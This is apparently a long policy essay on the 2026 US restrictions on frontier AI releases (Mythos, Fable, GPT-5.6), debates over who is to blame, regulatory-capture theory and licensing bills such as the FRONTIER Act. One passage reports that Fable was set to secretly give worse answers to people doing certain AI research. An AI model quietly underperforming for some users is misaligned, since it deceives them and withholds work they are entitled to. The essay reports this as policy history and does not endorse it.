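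Even if the government had to respond in some way, it did not have to require approval. It could have only found and patched flaws in public networks, or given defenders early access and let the developer decide when to release the model generally. Hashim's essay was about a nominally voluntary order, and in it he warned that Trump could easily change his mind. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #176 Part 2*, Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser, said that Trump would never support a formal licensing regime. The evidence makes a federal response to Mythos in 2026 look very likely, but it does not show that companies would inevitably need the government's consent.

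### Mowshowitz on who is to blame

In his post on GPT-5.6, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses who is to blame for the new policy, which he says he did not see anyone defend. When he attacked it, opponents of regulation replied that he must have wanted it, since he had warned of the problem and called for laws. Matjaž Leonardis made a more careful version of this complaint, saying that people who had spent months making government control of AI seem legitimate should explain why they objected once it came.

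Mowshowitz answers his critics with an analogy to Covid. In January 2020, some people warned that the virus would spread and urged the government to prepare. The government did very little, then improvised lockdown rules in March. By the critics' reasoning, the people who gave the warning caused the lockdowns and should have been pleased with them. In a shorter example, he warns of a termite risk, and when termites turn up, someone else burns down his house.

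The parable is a good argument against inferring that someone who predicts a measure must have wanted it. It is less helpful for explaining causes. By March 2020 people were falling ill in large numbers, and officials would have had to respond even if no one had warned them in January. The White House, by contrast, objected to wider access to Mythos to prevent attacks that had not yet happened. Officials were acting on an expectation of harm, which warnings can influence much more than they can influence the number of people who are sick.

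His main causal claim, which does not depend on the parable, is that the White House would have restricted GPT-5.6 even without the June order, because OpenAI had already agreed to let officials review its models and the White House had made clear that it "wasn't asking". He regards both the order and the talk of danger as symptoms of a real problem. The record supports him about the order. Officials had opposed the expansion of Mythos a month before Trump signed the order, and they removed Fable under export-control law. But the government's ability to act without the order does not show that it would have acted without the warnings.

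A commenter called SE Gyges raised a more awkward objection, that Mowshowitz had told his readers three weeks earlier that they should be happy about the order. Mowshowitz concedes that the objection is "centrally fair" and reprints what he wrote. He had said that the order gave the executive branch essentially unlimited leverage and that a company would find it hard to refuse the president, but that the order was still better than nothing. The order was soon abused in the ways he had described.

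Mowshowitz therefore foresaw the danger and supported the measure anyway. He argues that "something in this vein" was going to happen whatever he said, and that better-drafted proposals such as SB 1047 had already failed. This is a respectable reason for accepting a bad measure, but it depends on his claim of inevitability. If the White House could have settled for patching software, his support for the order is harder to excuse.

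His critics think advocates should have said less. In *The Once and Future Fable 5*, Mowshowitz compares Anthropic to a company that makes X-ray glasses and gets blamed for mentioning that they let people see through walls. Silence would not have changed what the glasses could do. Anthropic also could not easily have recruited 50 organisations to repair their software without telling them why the work was urgent. This is a strong defence of reporting what Mythos did in tests, but a weaker one of years of speculation about extinction, which advocates could have left out while saying just as much about cyberattacks.

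### How missing rules produced improvised control

Hashim made the argument about missing rules in Transformer at the start of May, before there was an order. He wrote that the White House had no specific authority to block the wider release of Mythos and no concrete threshold for deciding when to do so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, and the government's leverage was its power to make an already poor relationship worse. He attributed this to "the absence of actual regulation", after years in which researchers proposed frameworks and legislators failed to adopt one. Ball had already called the arrangement an improvised licensing regime.

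The thought experiment that opens *Leviathan Waking* shows most clearly how a lack of rules turns into arbitrary control. Ball imagines a country with a large drug industry and no agency to approve medicines. A company that has long campaigned for regulation announces a cancer cure that is lethal at a slightly higher dose, and restricts it to patients it can monitor. The government offers a voluntary safety review, but the company skips it and later sells the drug. A handful of patients end up in hospital. The company explains that new drugs often have side effects like this and that the benefits are much larger. Officials who have never regulated a drug hear only that people are in hospital, and they ban it indefinitely. Nobody can tell whether the officials want the company to fix this side effect, eliminate all side effects, or apologize.

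The real Food and Drug Administration cannot behave like that, because its licensing statute requires it to give written reasons and lets the company appeal. Ball wants institutions that stand between politicians and companies and give both sides rules to follow. He says he is not asking for an "FDA for AI".

He also separates questions politicians can answer well from those they cannot. When Fable came out, Anthropic had set it to secretly give worse answers to people doing certain kinds of AI research. Users thought this unfair, which they could judge without technical tests, and the company soon backed down. The severity of a jailbreak, however, is a technical question that depends on what an attacker gains from it and how it compares with other jailbreaks. White House officials tried to answer that question in a few days, with little technical knowledge and a grudge against the company.

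The administration caused part of the shortage of expertise itself. Ball reports that senior officials dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment. The rest of its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos and could not even communicate with other agencies. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, blames Andreessen and Sacks for misguiding the government and leaving it "utterly unprepared". Their influence may explain why Congress had passed no law, but not why officials stopped using their own testers during a crisis. Officials are still responsible for their own decisions, and these left the government even less prepared.

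Ball holds the opponents of regulation partly to blame. For a year, he writes, some officials and their outside allies sang "a lullaby" about frontier risks. A draft executive order leaked seven months earlier had dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion", and its supporters considered state transparency laws a bigger threat than the risks those laws addressed. Ball regrets not countering this advice more forcefully while he was in the White House.

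He then predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until a safety standard existed. That forecast failed within two weeks, when officials let both Fable and GPT-5.6 go on general sale before finishing the framework. Mowshowitz, responding to Ball's essay, had expected officials to relent after some delay because holding the models back would be too painful. Without a standard, officials could approve models as abruptly as they had refused them, which fits Ball's earlier warning about chaotic and unpredictable control better than his forecast of constant refusal.

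### Whether an earlier law would have helped

The government did have a law to use in June, an export-control statute that gave officials enough discretion to remove Fable by private letter in an afternoon. McGuire told Schneider that the Biden administration had also written export controls on models, which its successor was not enforcing. McGuire added that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology. A similar exemption in June would have spared Anthropic's foreign employees in America. The episode suggests that a law prevents improvisation only if it limits what officials may do, and that officials may leave a predecessor's rules unenforced.

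By late 2025, at least 38 states had passed some form of AI legislation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*. One of these laws, California's SB 53, required transparency but set no standard for deciding whether a model was fit for release.

McGuire has some sympathy for officials who had to write rules in a hurry. The Biden administration spent a year discussing a single rule on the international spread of AI, and companies complained whenever it updated its controls. He still blames the Trump administration for doing its "homework the night before". Ball doubts that a technical standard would have lasted, since one written in June might be irrelevant by September. A law passed in 2024 would have helped most by requiring written reasons and allowing appeals, because new models would not make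 those provisions outdated.

Politics could have weakened even that law. At the end of June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss the heads of almost any agency at will, and Mowshowitz thinks this makes it much harder to keep an AI regulator out of partisan politics. An agency whose head the president can dismiss might have banned Fable just as quickly, but it would have had to give Anthropic a reason that a court could examine.

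A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, suggests some of what officials lacked. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that it would formally authorise CAISI, give it $100 million a year, and set up a system of third-party audits. With those provisions in force, officials could have asked a funded agency or an outside auditor how serious the Fable jailbreak was, though they would still have had to want an answer.

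### The interests of those who hold this view

Some of the people who make this case have a reason to deny responsibility for the result. Hashim presented the June order as proof of what safety advocates had long argued. When the GPT-5.6 limits appeared three weeks later, he wrote that it was foolish to blame safety activists for the chaos. These statements are consistent if capable models caused the regulation and the lack of rules shaped it. They also make it easy to credit advocates with foresight and blame every failure on their opponents. Andreessen has the opposite interest, since he backed the president whose officials imposed the limits. Ball is defending colleagues from his time in the White House, and his new employer would benefit from predictable rules.

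The argument about missing rules also has supporters outside the safety movement. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, an advocate of open technology, complained of a "total lack of rules" for switching off a model. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation and that it is hard to build "when there's a moving target".

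On 26 June Marcus endorsed Hashim's defence of the activists. But two weeks earlier, in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, he had written that the government panicked over Fable and that Anthropic had largely "brought this on themselves" by overselling doom and repeatedly calling for export controls. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he also blamed safety campaigners for exaggerating what AI could do until governments wanted to seize it. He can hold these opinions without contradiction, because exaggerated warnings may have made officials more afraid of Mythos, while opponents of regulation left them with no orderly way to act on that fear.

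## The view that licensing serves the companies that ask for it

Some critics believe that frontier developers asked for regulation to keep competitors out, and talked about danger to get it. This view is more suspicious than blaming safety warnings for government approval requirements, since critics who do that can still believe the warnings were honest. Because it is a claim about the companies' motives, it could be true even if their warnings had no effect on the White House. It rests on an economic theory much older than AI regulation, and some people who apply the theory to AI leave out the parts that don't support their argument.

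### Stigler's theory of regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry normally acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation mainly serves the industry. According to Stigler, most people at the time thought either that regulation protected the public or that it came out of a political process too unpredictable to explain.

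In his account, the state can coerce people and companies cannot, so an industry can use the state's power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or hold back substitutes, as when butter producers try to suppress margarine. Because subsidies attract new firms that share the money, Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political influence would try to control entry. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The public loses more from such rules than the industry gains, but voters cannot decide each rule separately and have to leave the decisions to representatives with wide discretion.

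Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. He expected a state to allow heavier trucks if many of its farmers owned trucks, if its railways carried freight over long distances, where trucks competed less, and if its roads could bear the weight. Together these factors explained about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Economic interests clearly mattered. But Stigler included the condition of the roads because the public would not want heavy trucks to damage them, so his test does not show that regulation serves industry alone.

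He also described limits on what an industry can gain from regulation. Regulatory procedures are slow and expensive, and the political process lets outsiders influence the industry's decisions. Small firms also have more influence over officials than over the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received a quota equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. On this evidence, a licensing law for AI might treat small companies better than the large ones that had asked for it.

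Stigler's article is now the standard reference for regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. He never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Some later readers found him too sweeping, and an assessment that ProMarket published fifty years later lists first among the article's weaknesses that Stigler "overclaims". Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended the theory, holds a milder version, in which a rule can make people safer and still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises his view. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine works far more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. Peltzman's version is easier to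 apply to AI, since it does not require anyone to have designed the rules for a company's benefit.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that openly asked the government to protect it from competitors would get little sympathy, so Stigler's theory needs to explain how such rules win public support. Bruce Yandle offered an explanation in 1983. He had gone to work for the federal government in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it. He also found that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose expensive rules, and sometimes feared that he would get rid of them.

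Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. Regulators are also content with them because they are easy to administer.

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* explains that the two groups do different jobs. Baptists give a rule its public justification and check that officials enforce it, while bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on getting it passed. Yandle thought neither could succeed alone. The two groups also want slightly different rules. A Baptist might want to ban Sunday drinking altogether, but a bootlegger wants to ban only Sunday sales.

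Because of that difference, the details of a rule are evidence of whose interests shaped it. Yandle's warning signs include stricter requirements for new firms than for old ones, exemptions for existing firms, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result. For example, a 1977 American clean-air law required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, as did the producers of dirty coal. The theory also predicts that rules with both kinds of support will last, since anyone who wants to repeal them has to defeat both groups.

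In these examples the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people. Yandle noticed a change in the late 1990s, when businesses that stood to gain from climate policy began making the moral case for it themselves. On Earth Day in 1998, American corn growers, who wanted to save a subsidy for ethanol, praised the fuel's effect on global warming.

### Altman's testimony and Andreessen's argument

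Sam Altman gave critics a convenient example when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, he proposed creating an agency that would license AI projects once their capabilities passed a set level, and that could also take a licence away. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, afterwards called him "night and day compared to other CEOs". GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to build large models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The heads of Google and Microsoft also endorsed regulation. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* treats this as a major breakthrough, because large technology companies had until then fought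 regulation.

Yandle discussed the testimony in 2024, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He thought Altman's moral appeal "may well be altruistic" and that nobody could know. But he also considered Altman a potential bootlegger, because OpenAI would have a head start and help set the standards that everyone else had to meet.

Marc Andreessen had already used the theory in a June 2023 essay. He called the Baptists "naive ideologues" and the bootleggers "cynical operators", and predicted that the bootleggers would get their cartel while the Baptists wondered what had gone wrong (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). He repeated the charge on a podcast the next month, saying that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" that nobody could enter without fleets of lawyers and former officials, and that they were lobbying against open-source models as well as start-ups (Confino, *VC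 billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, 2023). His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, declined to say which companies he meant.

Andreessen departs from Yandle's theory by saying that the Baptists usually lose. Yandle's Baptists get the law they campaigned for, and in the Sunday-closing case both they and the bootleggers gain. If Andreessen is right, safety groups that support licensing are making a mistake by their own standards, and he needs to show that licensing would leave AI about as dangerous as before. His main example, the Dodd-Frank reforms, shows at most that large banks can remain dominant after a reform, not that the reform failed to make them safer. Peltzman uses the same law to illustrate how a rule can both improve safety and reduce competition. Andreessen also had his own interests, since he sat on Meta's board and his firm invests in start-ups that a licensing law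 might burden.

Altman's later testimony fits poorly with the claim that he wanted licences as protection from competitors. When he next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he asked for regulation that "does not slow us down", as Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* He told Senator Ted Cruz at the same hearing that China was not far behind. If he had wanted licensing to protect his company, he should have wanted it more as competitors caught up, yet he asked for lighter regulation. But the 2023 hearing was about safety and the 2025 hearing was about beating China, and he may have told each set of senators what they wanted to hear. Neither hearing is therefore good evidence of what he believed.

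### Howard's argument about concentrated power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, objected to licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and ways of enforcing them. He remarked that many of its authors had connections with OpenAI or Google, but his objection does not depend on anyone's motives.

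The argument starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose model that can't be misused, just as nobody can make a pen that can't be used to write a blackmail letter. On this view, a regulator who insists on safe models must deny the public direct access and allow only a restricted service. People inside the companies keep the full model, which they can also use to build better ones. As AI grows more powerful, everyone else becomes desperate to close the gap, and will train their own models or steal existing ones. Licensing widens the gap because newcomers need permission before they can try to match the leaders. Companies would also have every reason to capture the licensing board, since it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

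Howard would instead regulate particular uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and encourage open-source models so that more people can find and counter threats. Events in June supported part of his argument. Andrew Curran observed that the GPT-5.6 limits slowed releases but not training. This is close to the division Howard feared between insiders and everyone else.

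Some of Howard's other claims are in tension. He says that restrictions on training would concentrate power, but also that nobody could enforce them, because volunteers can pool their home computers to train a model and anyone can copy a stolen one. If the controls are that weak, they will not protect the leading companies for long. Howard could reply that they would still stop people who obey the law, leaving the best models to licensed companies and thieves. His alternative also depends on openness helping defenders more than attackers. Anthropic acted on the opposite assumption with Mythos when it gave 50 organisations time to repair their software first. An open release would have let many more people work on the repairs, but it would also have given attackers the same tool on the same day.

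### Whether companies use fear to win regulation

By 2025 Andreessen's suspicion had become common among Trump's officials. Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris that February that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" and a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as Platformer later recalled. He pressed the second charge hardest against Anthropic. Sacks's version adds a method, fearmongering, to Stigler's theory. If he is right, companies that want protection will emphasize the dangers of AI in their lobbying and ask for strict rules. Two studies of industry influence offer a partial test of this.

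For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. The interviews took place in January and February 2024. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a company that developed general-purpose models. They defined capture as any policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, which covers lobbying for weak rules as well as strict ones. Each interviewee saw a table of ways companies influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

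Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Most experts feared that companies would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers had not yet succeeded commercially and so were not trying to build regulatory barriers against competitors. The other thought such barriers were irrelevant in an industry with billion-dollar training runs. Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy so far.

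A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks the law to require what the company already does. The rule costs that company little, while its competitors have to spend money to catch up. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how a whole industry behaves, and these took place two years before the government held back any model. But they also took place less than a year after Altman called for licensing, and few of the experts saw a campaign for barriers to entry. Wei and colleagues also questioned whether some accusations of capture were sincere, and cited Andreessen's as one that seemed to serve the accuser.

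In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to disregard for existing laws, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from the researchers' own collection. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances of capture, and only 11 articles contained none.

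Forty-nine of the articles also contained a narrative that tried to justify the capture. The most common, in 16% of all articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape at 15%. Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness came next. These are mostly arguments against regulation. If companies had been using fear to win support for strict rules, the articles should have contained different arguments. The one prominent appeal to fear was about other countries winning the AI race.

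The study is not well designed to test Sacks's charge. Its list of mechanisms includes playing down risks but not exaggerating them, although an entry for hype might catch some cases and the annotators also described narratives in their own words. The labels depended heavily on judgement. Before discussing them, the two annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. All the articles predate Mythos. Birhane and colleagues also say they make no claim about whether any of these mechanisms changed a rule.

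Even so, interviews and news reports, which have different weaknesses, both suggest that AI companies mostly sought weaker rules. That is consistent with Stigler's broad claim that industries pursue policies that benefit them, but it fits badly with his prediction that they will try to control who enters the market. Sacks could answer that Anthropic is an exception, and a study of the whole industry cannot rule that out. His charge fits OpenAI poorly, since Birhane and colleagues report that its president, Greg Brockman, joined Andreessen's own firm in backing a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies.

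### Alexander's reply

Accusations of a corporate plot multiplied in the autumn of 2026, after AI companies gave more dire warnings and suggested coordinating to slow AI progress. Some commentators said the companies wanted to advertise how powerful their products were, or to distract people from present harms. The most popular theory was that they wanted rules that would allow only a few well-connected firms to be trusted with AI. The blogger Scott Alexander called all these stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

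For the views of outside experts, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or more. He also names people who risked a lot of money to give their warnings. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

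Alexander's answer works well against the claim that the companies invented the fear, but it is weak against Andreessen, who never denied that the Baptists were sincere. Andreessen's argument depends on there being people who believe in the cause and gain nothing from it, and Alexander has shown that AI has many of them. The survey figures Alexander gives do not compare academics with company staff, so they don't fully support the phrase "just as concerned". They also don't measure support for licensing, since a researcher can think extinction fairly likely and still expect a licensing board to be useless.

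Alexander's case about company leaders is strongest for Dario Amodei. In October 2013, Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on the dangers of superintelligence, and others who shared the concern. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they would cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win.

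This makes it hard to believe that Amodei made up his fears to help Anthropic. The episode with Hedley is more useful evidence because it concerns policy, and it suggests that Amodei wanted developers to coordinate years before he had a company of his own to protect. Yet a coalition of leading laboratories under official supervision is also roughly what Andreessen means by a cartel. Alexander's evidence shows that the idea did not begin as a way to make money for Anthropic, but not that Amodei would notice its faults now that his company might profit from it. Brockman's questions, if Hedley remembers them correctly, also suggest that a single company can contain both Baptists and bootleggers, and that its lobbying may be a compromise between them.

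The claim that a plot to gain protection through licensing would be foolish looks more plausible after June, when the government restricted models from the two developers that critics most often accuse of seeking such protection. A company that describes its product as a danger to humanity gives the government a reason to take it away. A company interested only in profit could have campaigned against regulation, as much of the industry did.

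However, companies sometimes do foolish things, and licensing looked less risky in 2023. Altman was speaking to friendly senators, and the agency he proposed would have been more predictable than the White House of 2026. What happened three years later is poor evidence of what he expected at the time.

### Judging a proposal by its details

A person can sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it, which is why Yandle would not guess at Altman's motives. The content of a proposal is easier to examine. The licensing agency Altman described in 2023 does fairly well against Yandle's warning signs. It would have covered OpenAI and left most start-ups alone, whereas a typical bootlegger's rule exempts established firms and burdens new ones. But as Howard pointed out, any start-up that caught up with the leaders would have needed permission to overtake them. The agency's effect on competition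 would also have depended heavily on its safety standards, which nobody had written and on which OpenAI could expect to advise.

The former staffer's remark to Wei and colleagues suggests a stricter test: whether a company supports rules that would change its behavior. Support for a law that mirrors the company's existing practice is weak evidence of its convictions. Anthropic gave up revenue by withholding Mythos Preview, which is better evidence, though the decision also advertised the model's power.

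The approval regime of 2026 differed from the one Altman had asked for. Stigler accepted that governments sometimes force regulation on an industry, and the Fable directive is a clear example. Three large developers commented on the August framework, and outsiders cannot read it, so it looks more like the regulation Stigler had in mind. Developers that never wanted government approval may come to defend it once they have a role in the system. If they do, Stigler's theory predicts that they will resist publishing the terms and admitting newcomers.

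## What safety groups have asked for

Safety groups have never agreed on one policy. In 2023 some of their researchers proposed licensing for the most dangerous models, while others wanted a pause in training. Over the next two years many advocates focused on transparency rules. After Mythos they began asking for outside audits and a legal power to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI waited for the government's consent before a release in June, but none of the leading federal proposals of 2026 would require companies to do this for every release.

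### From licensing to transparency and back

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Others have supported licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, lists three of its public supporters as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who ran companies that would have needed licences, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND.

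The state bills were less demanding. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a "kill switch" (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). It would also have required them to hire outside auditors, but not to obtain a licence. Anthropic (2025) endorsed its successor, the transparency law SB 53, and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047.

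Amodei (2026) later explained this retreat in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Many advocates, Anthropic included, therefore asked for measures that would gather evidence and keep stricter options open. His account simplifies the record, since *Certified Safe* cites his own Senate testimony of July 2023 as support for approval. But it does explain why people who expected catastrophe campaigned for disclosure for two years.

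Government approval was still being proposed in Congress in 2025. A Senate bill, summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would have barred anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they complied with an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy.

### The white paper of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and careful case for licensing. Jeremy Howard attacked this white paper, although he is thanked in its acknowledgements for his comments. Its 24 contributors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and research organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. One of them, Yo Shavit, defended compute thresholds against Joshua Achiam three years later.

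The paper starts from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once many people have it, and models can spread quickly. Since dangerous abilities may not be foreseen, review would begin with models that could be dangerous, before anyone knew whether they were. Anderljung and colleagues suggested first filtering for models trained with a very large amount of computation, and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

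Government, industry and outside experts would write the safety standards together, and developers would register with a regulator and report to it. Before release, a developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people could control it, and outside experts would examine the results. The model would be released freely, released with safeguards, or withheld, depending on the assessed risk. If someone later discovered a new capability, the developer would have to repeat the assessment and update the safeguards.

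These measures would not require a licence. Anderljung and colleagues described licensing as one of several ways to get companies to follow the standards, along with voluntary certification and a supervisory authority that punished breaches afterwards. A licence would cover release and possibly development. They thought licensing suited only the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might burden developers far more than the risks justified.

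By the spring of 2026, Mythos had largely met the first of those conditions. It is less clear that the second had been met, because Congress had not tried any other kind of regulation. Officials sought to control releases without first setting standards, which the white paper put at the start of the process.

### A certificate for each model

*Certified Safe* turns the general idea into a procedure. It follows the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

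1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies to the regulator before it starts.
2. The regulator grants a training authorisation, which records the model's details, a timetable and forecasts of its capabilities, and confirms that agreed security measures are in place.
3. During training, which the regulator monitors, it draws up the requirements for legal release, called the certification basis. The company plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement.
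4. After training, the experiments take place and the regulator checks the results against the list.
5. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

Approval remains conditional after the fifth step. The company may legally offer the model only on the card's terms and only while it maintains the required safety and security measures.

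Under this procedure, Anthropic and the regulator would have argued about jailbreaks while Fable was still in training, and customers would not have lost a product they were already using. Anthropic would also have had a written requirement to meet.

*Certified Safe* says the main unsolved problems include writing a specific and complete list of requirements and designing experiments reliable enough to prove that a model meets them. It also warns that companies might use uncertified models internally, that a compute threshold might cover harmless models, and that the process could slow American innovation. Its urgent recommendations in 2024 were to improve evaluations, begin defining what makes a model ready for release, and track the use of computing power better.

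The comparison with aviation is therefore more a goal for AI regulation than an argument for it. American commercial flights caused two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but the FAA can ask for tests that engineers trust. *Certified Safe* is also relevant to Achiam's complaint that safety groups had no release standard ready. A government could have used the paper's procedure two years later, but it would still have had to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to come off the market, which was the question officials faced in June.

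### The proposals of 2026

Amodei published his June essay the day after Anthropic released Fable to the public, and two days before the government forced it off the market. He wanted frontier models to undergo testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and wanted the government to block or reverse releases that did not meet high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, gave the details. OpenAI had just proposed a different approach in its own blueprint. Transformer reported that the blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory but give the centre no power to "approve or block deployments".

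On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). They took it from the Great American AI Act, a long draft they had released in June. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own bill.

**Who is covered.** Anthropic's framework applies to developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26 operations and adds duties as companies grow. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, every developer above that threshold must publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Companies with revenues above $50 million and at least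 $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Only those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must submit to continuous independent verification.

A laboratory with a dangerous model but modest sales would be exempt from that last duty. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the thresholds but has no provision for lowering them. Anthropic, by contrast, warns in its framework that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that the law might later need a threshold based on capabilities.

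All of these proposals rely, at least at first, on private evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would have a new under secretary in the Commerce Department license the evaluators, though not the models themselves, and revoke the licence of any evaluator whose approved models turned out to be inadequately safe. Anthropic's framework calls for evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. It also raises the possibility of licensing them, and of rating them and assigning the best at random so that companies cannot choose a lenient one.

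Anthropic's October draft bill is looser. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department if they found an imminent danger.

**When the government may block a model.** Anthropic's framework would give the government less power than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in an uncertified type of plane, but under the framework a developer could release a model without prior approval. An agency would then read the published assessments. It could act if documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Its remedies might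 include fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. The framework presents all of this as a set of options, and under one of them the agency would have to go to court each time.

The FRONTIER Act would allow quicker action on narrower grounds. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to give the reasons for every order and the conditions for lifting it, and would bear the burden of proof at any hearing the company demanded. The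 October draft uses the same figures for deaths and damage but would require the department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

If the FRONTIER Act had been law in June, federal officials using its emergency procedure would have had to explain in writing how a model that repaired insecure code threatened casualties or property damage on that scale. That procedure would have been their only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. They might still have used export controls if they gave another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

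The Act's definitions could also have caused Anthropic trouble. The Act excludes harm from information only if people can also find that information in a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes Fable. So the fact that two older models could find the same weaknesses might not have helped Anthropic much.

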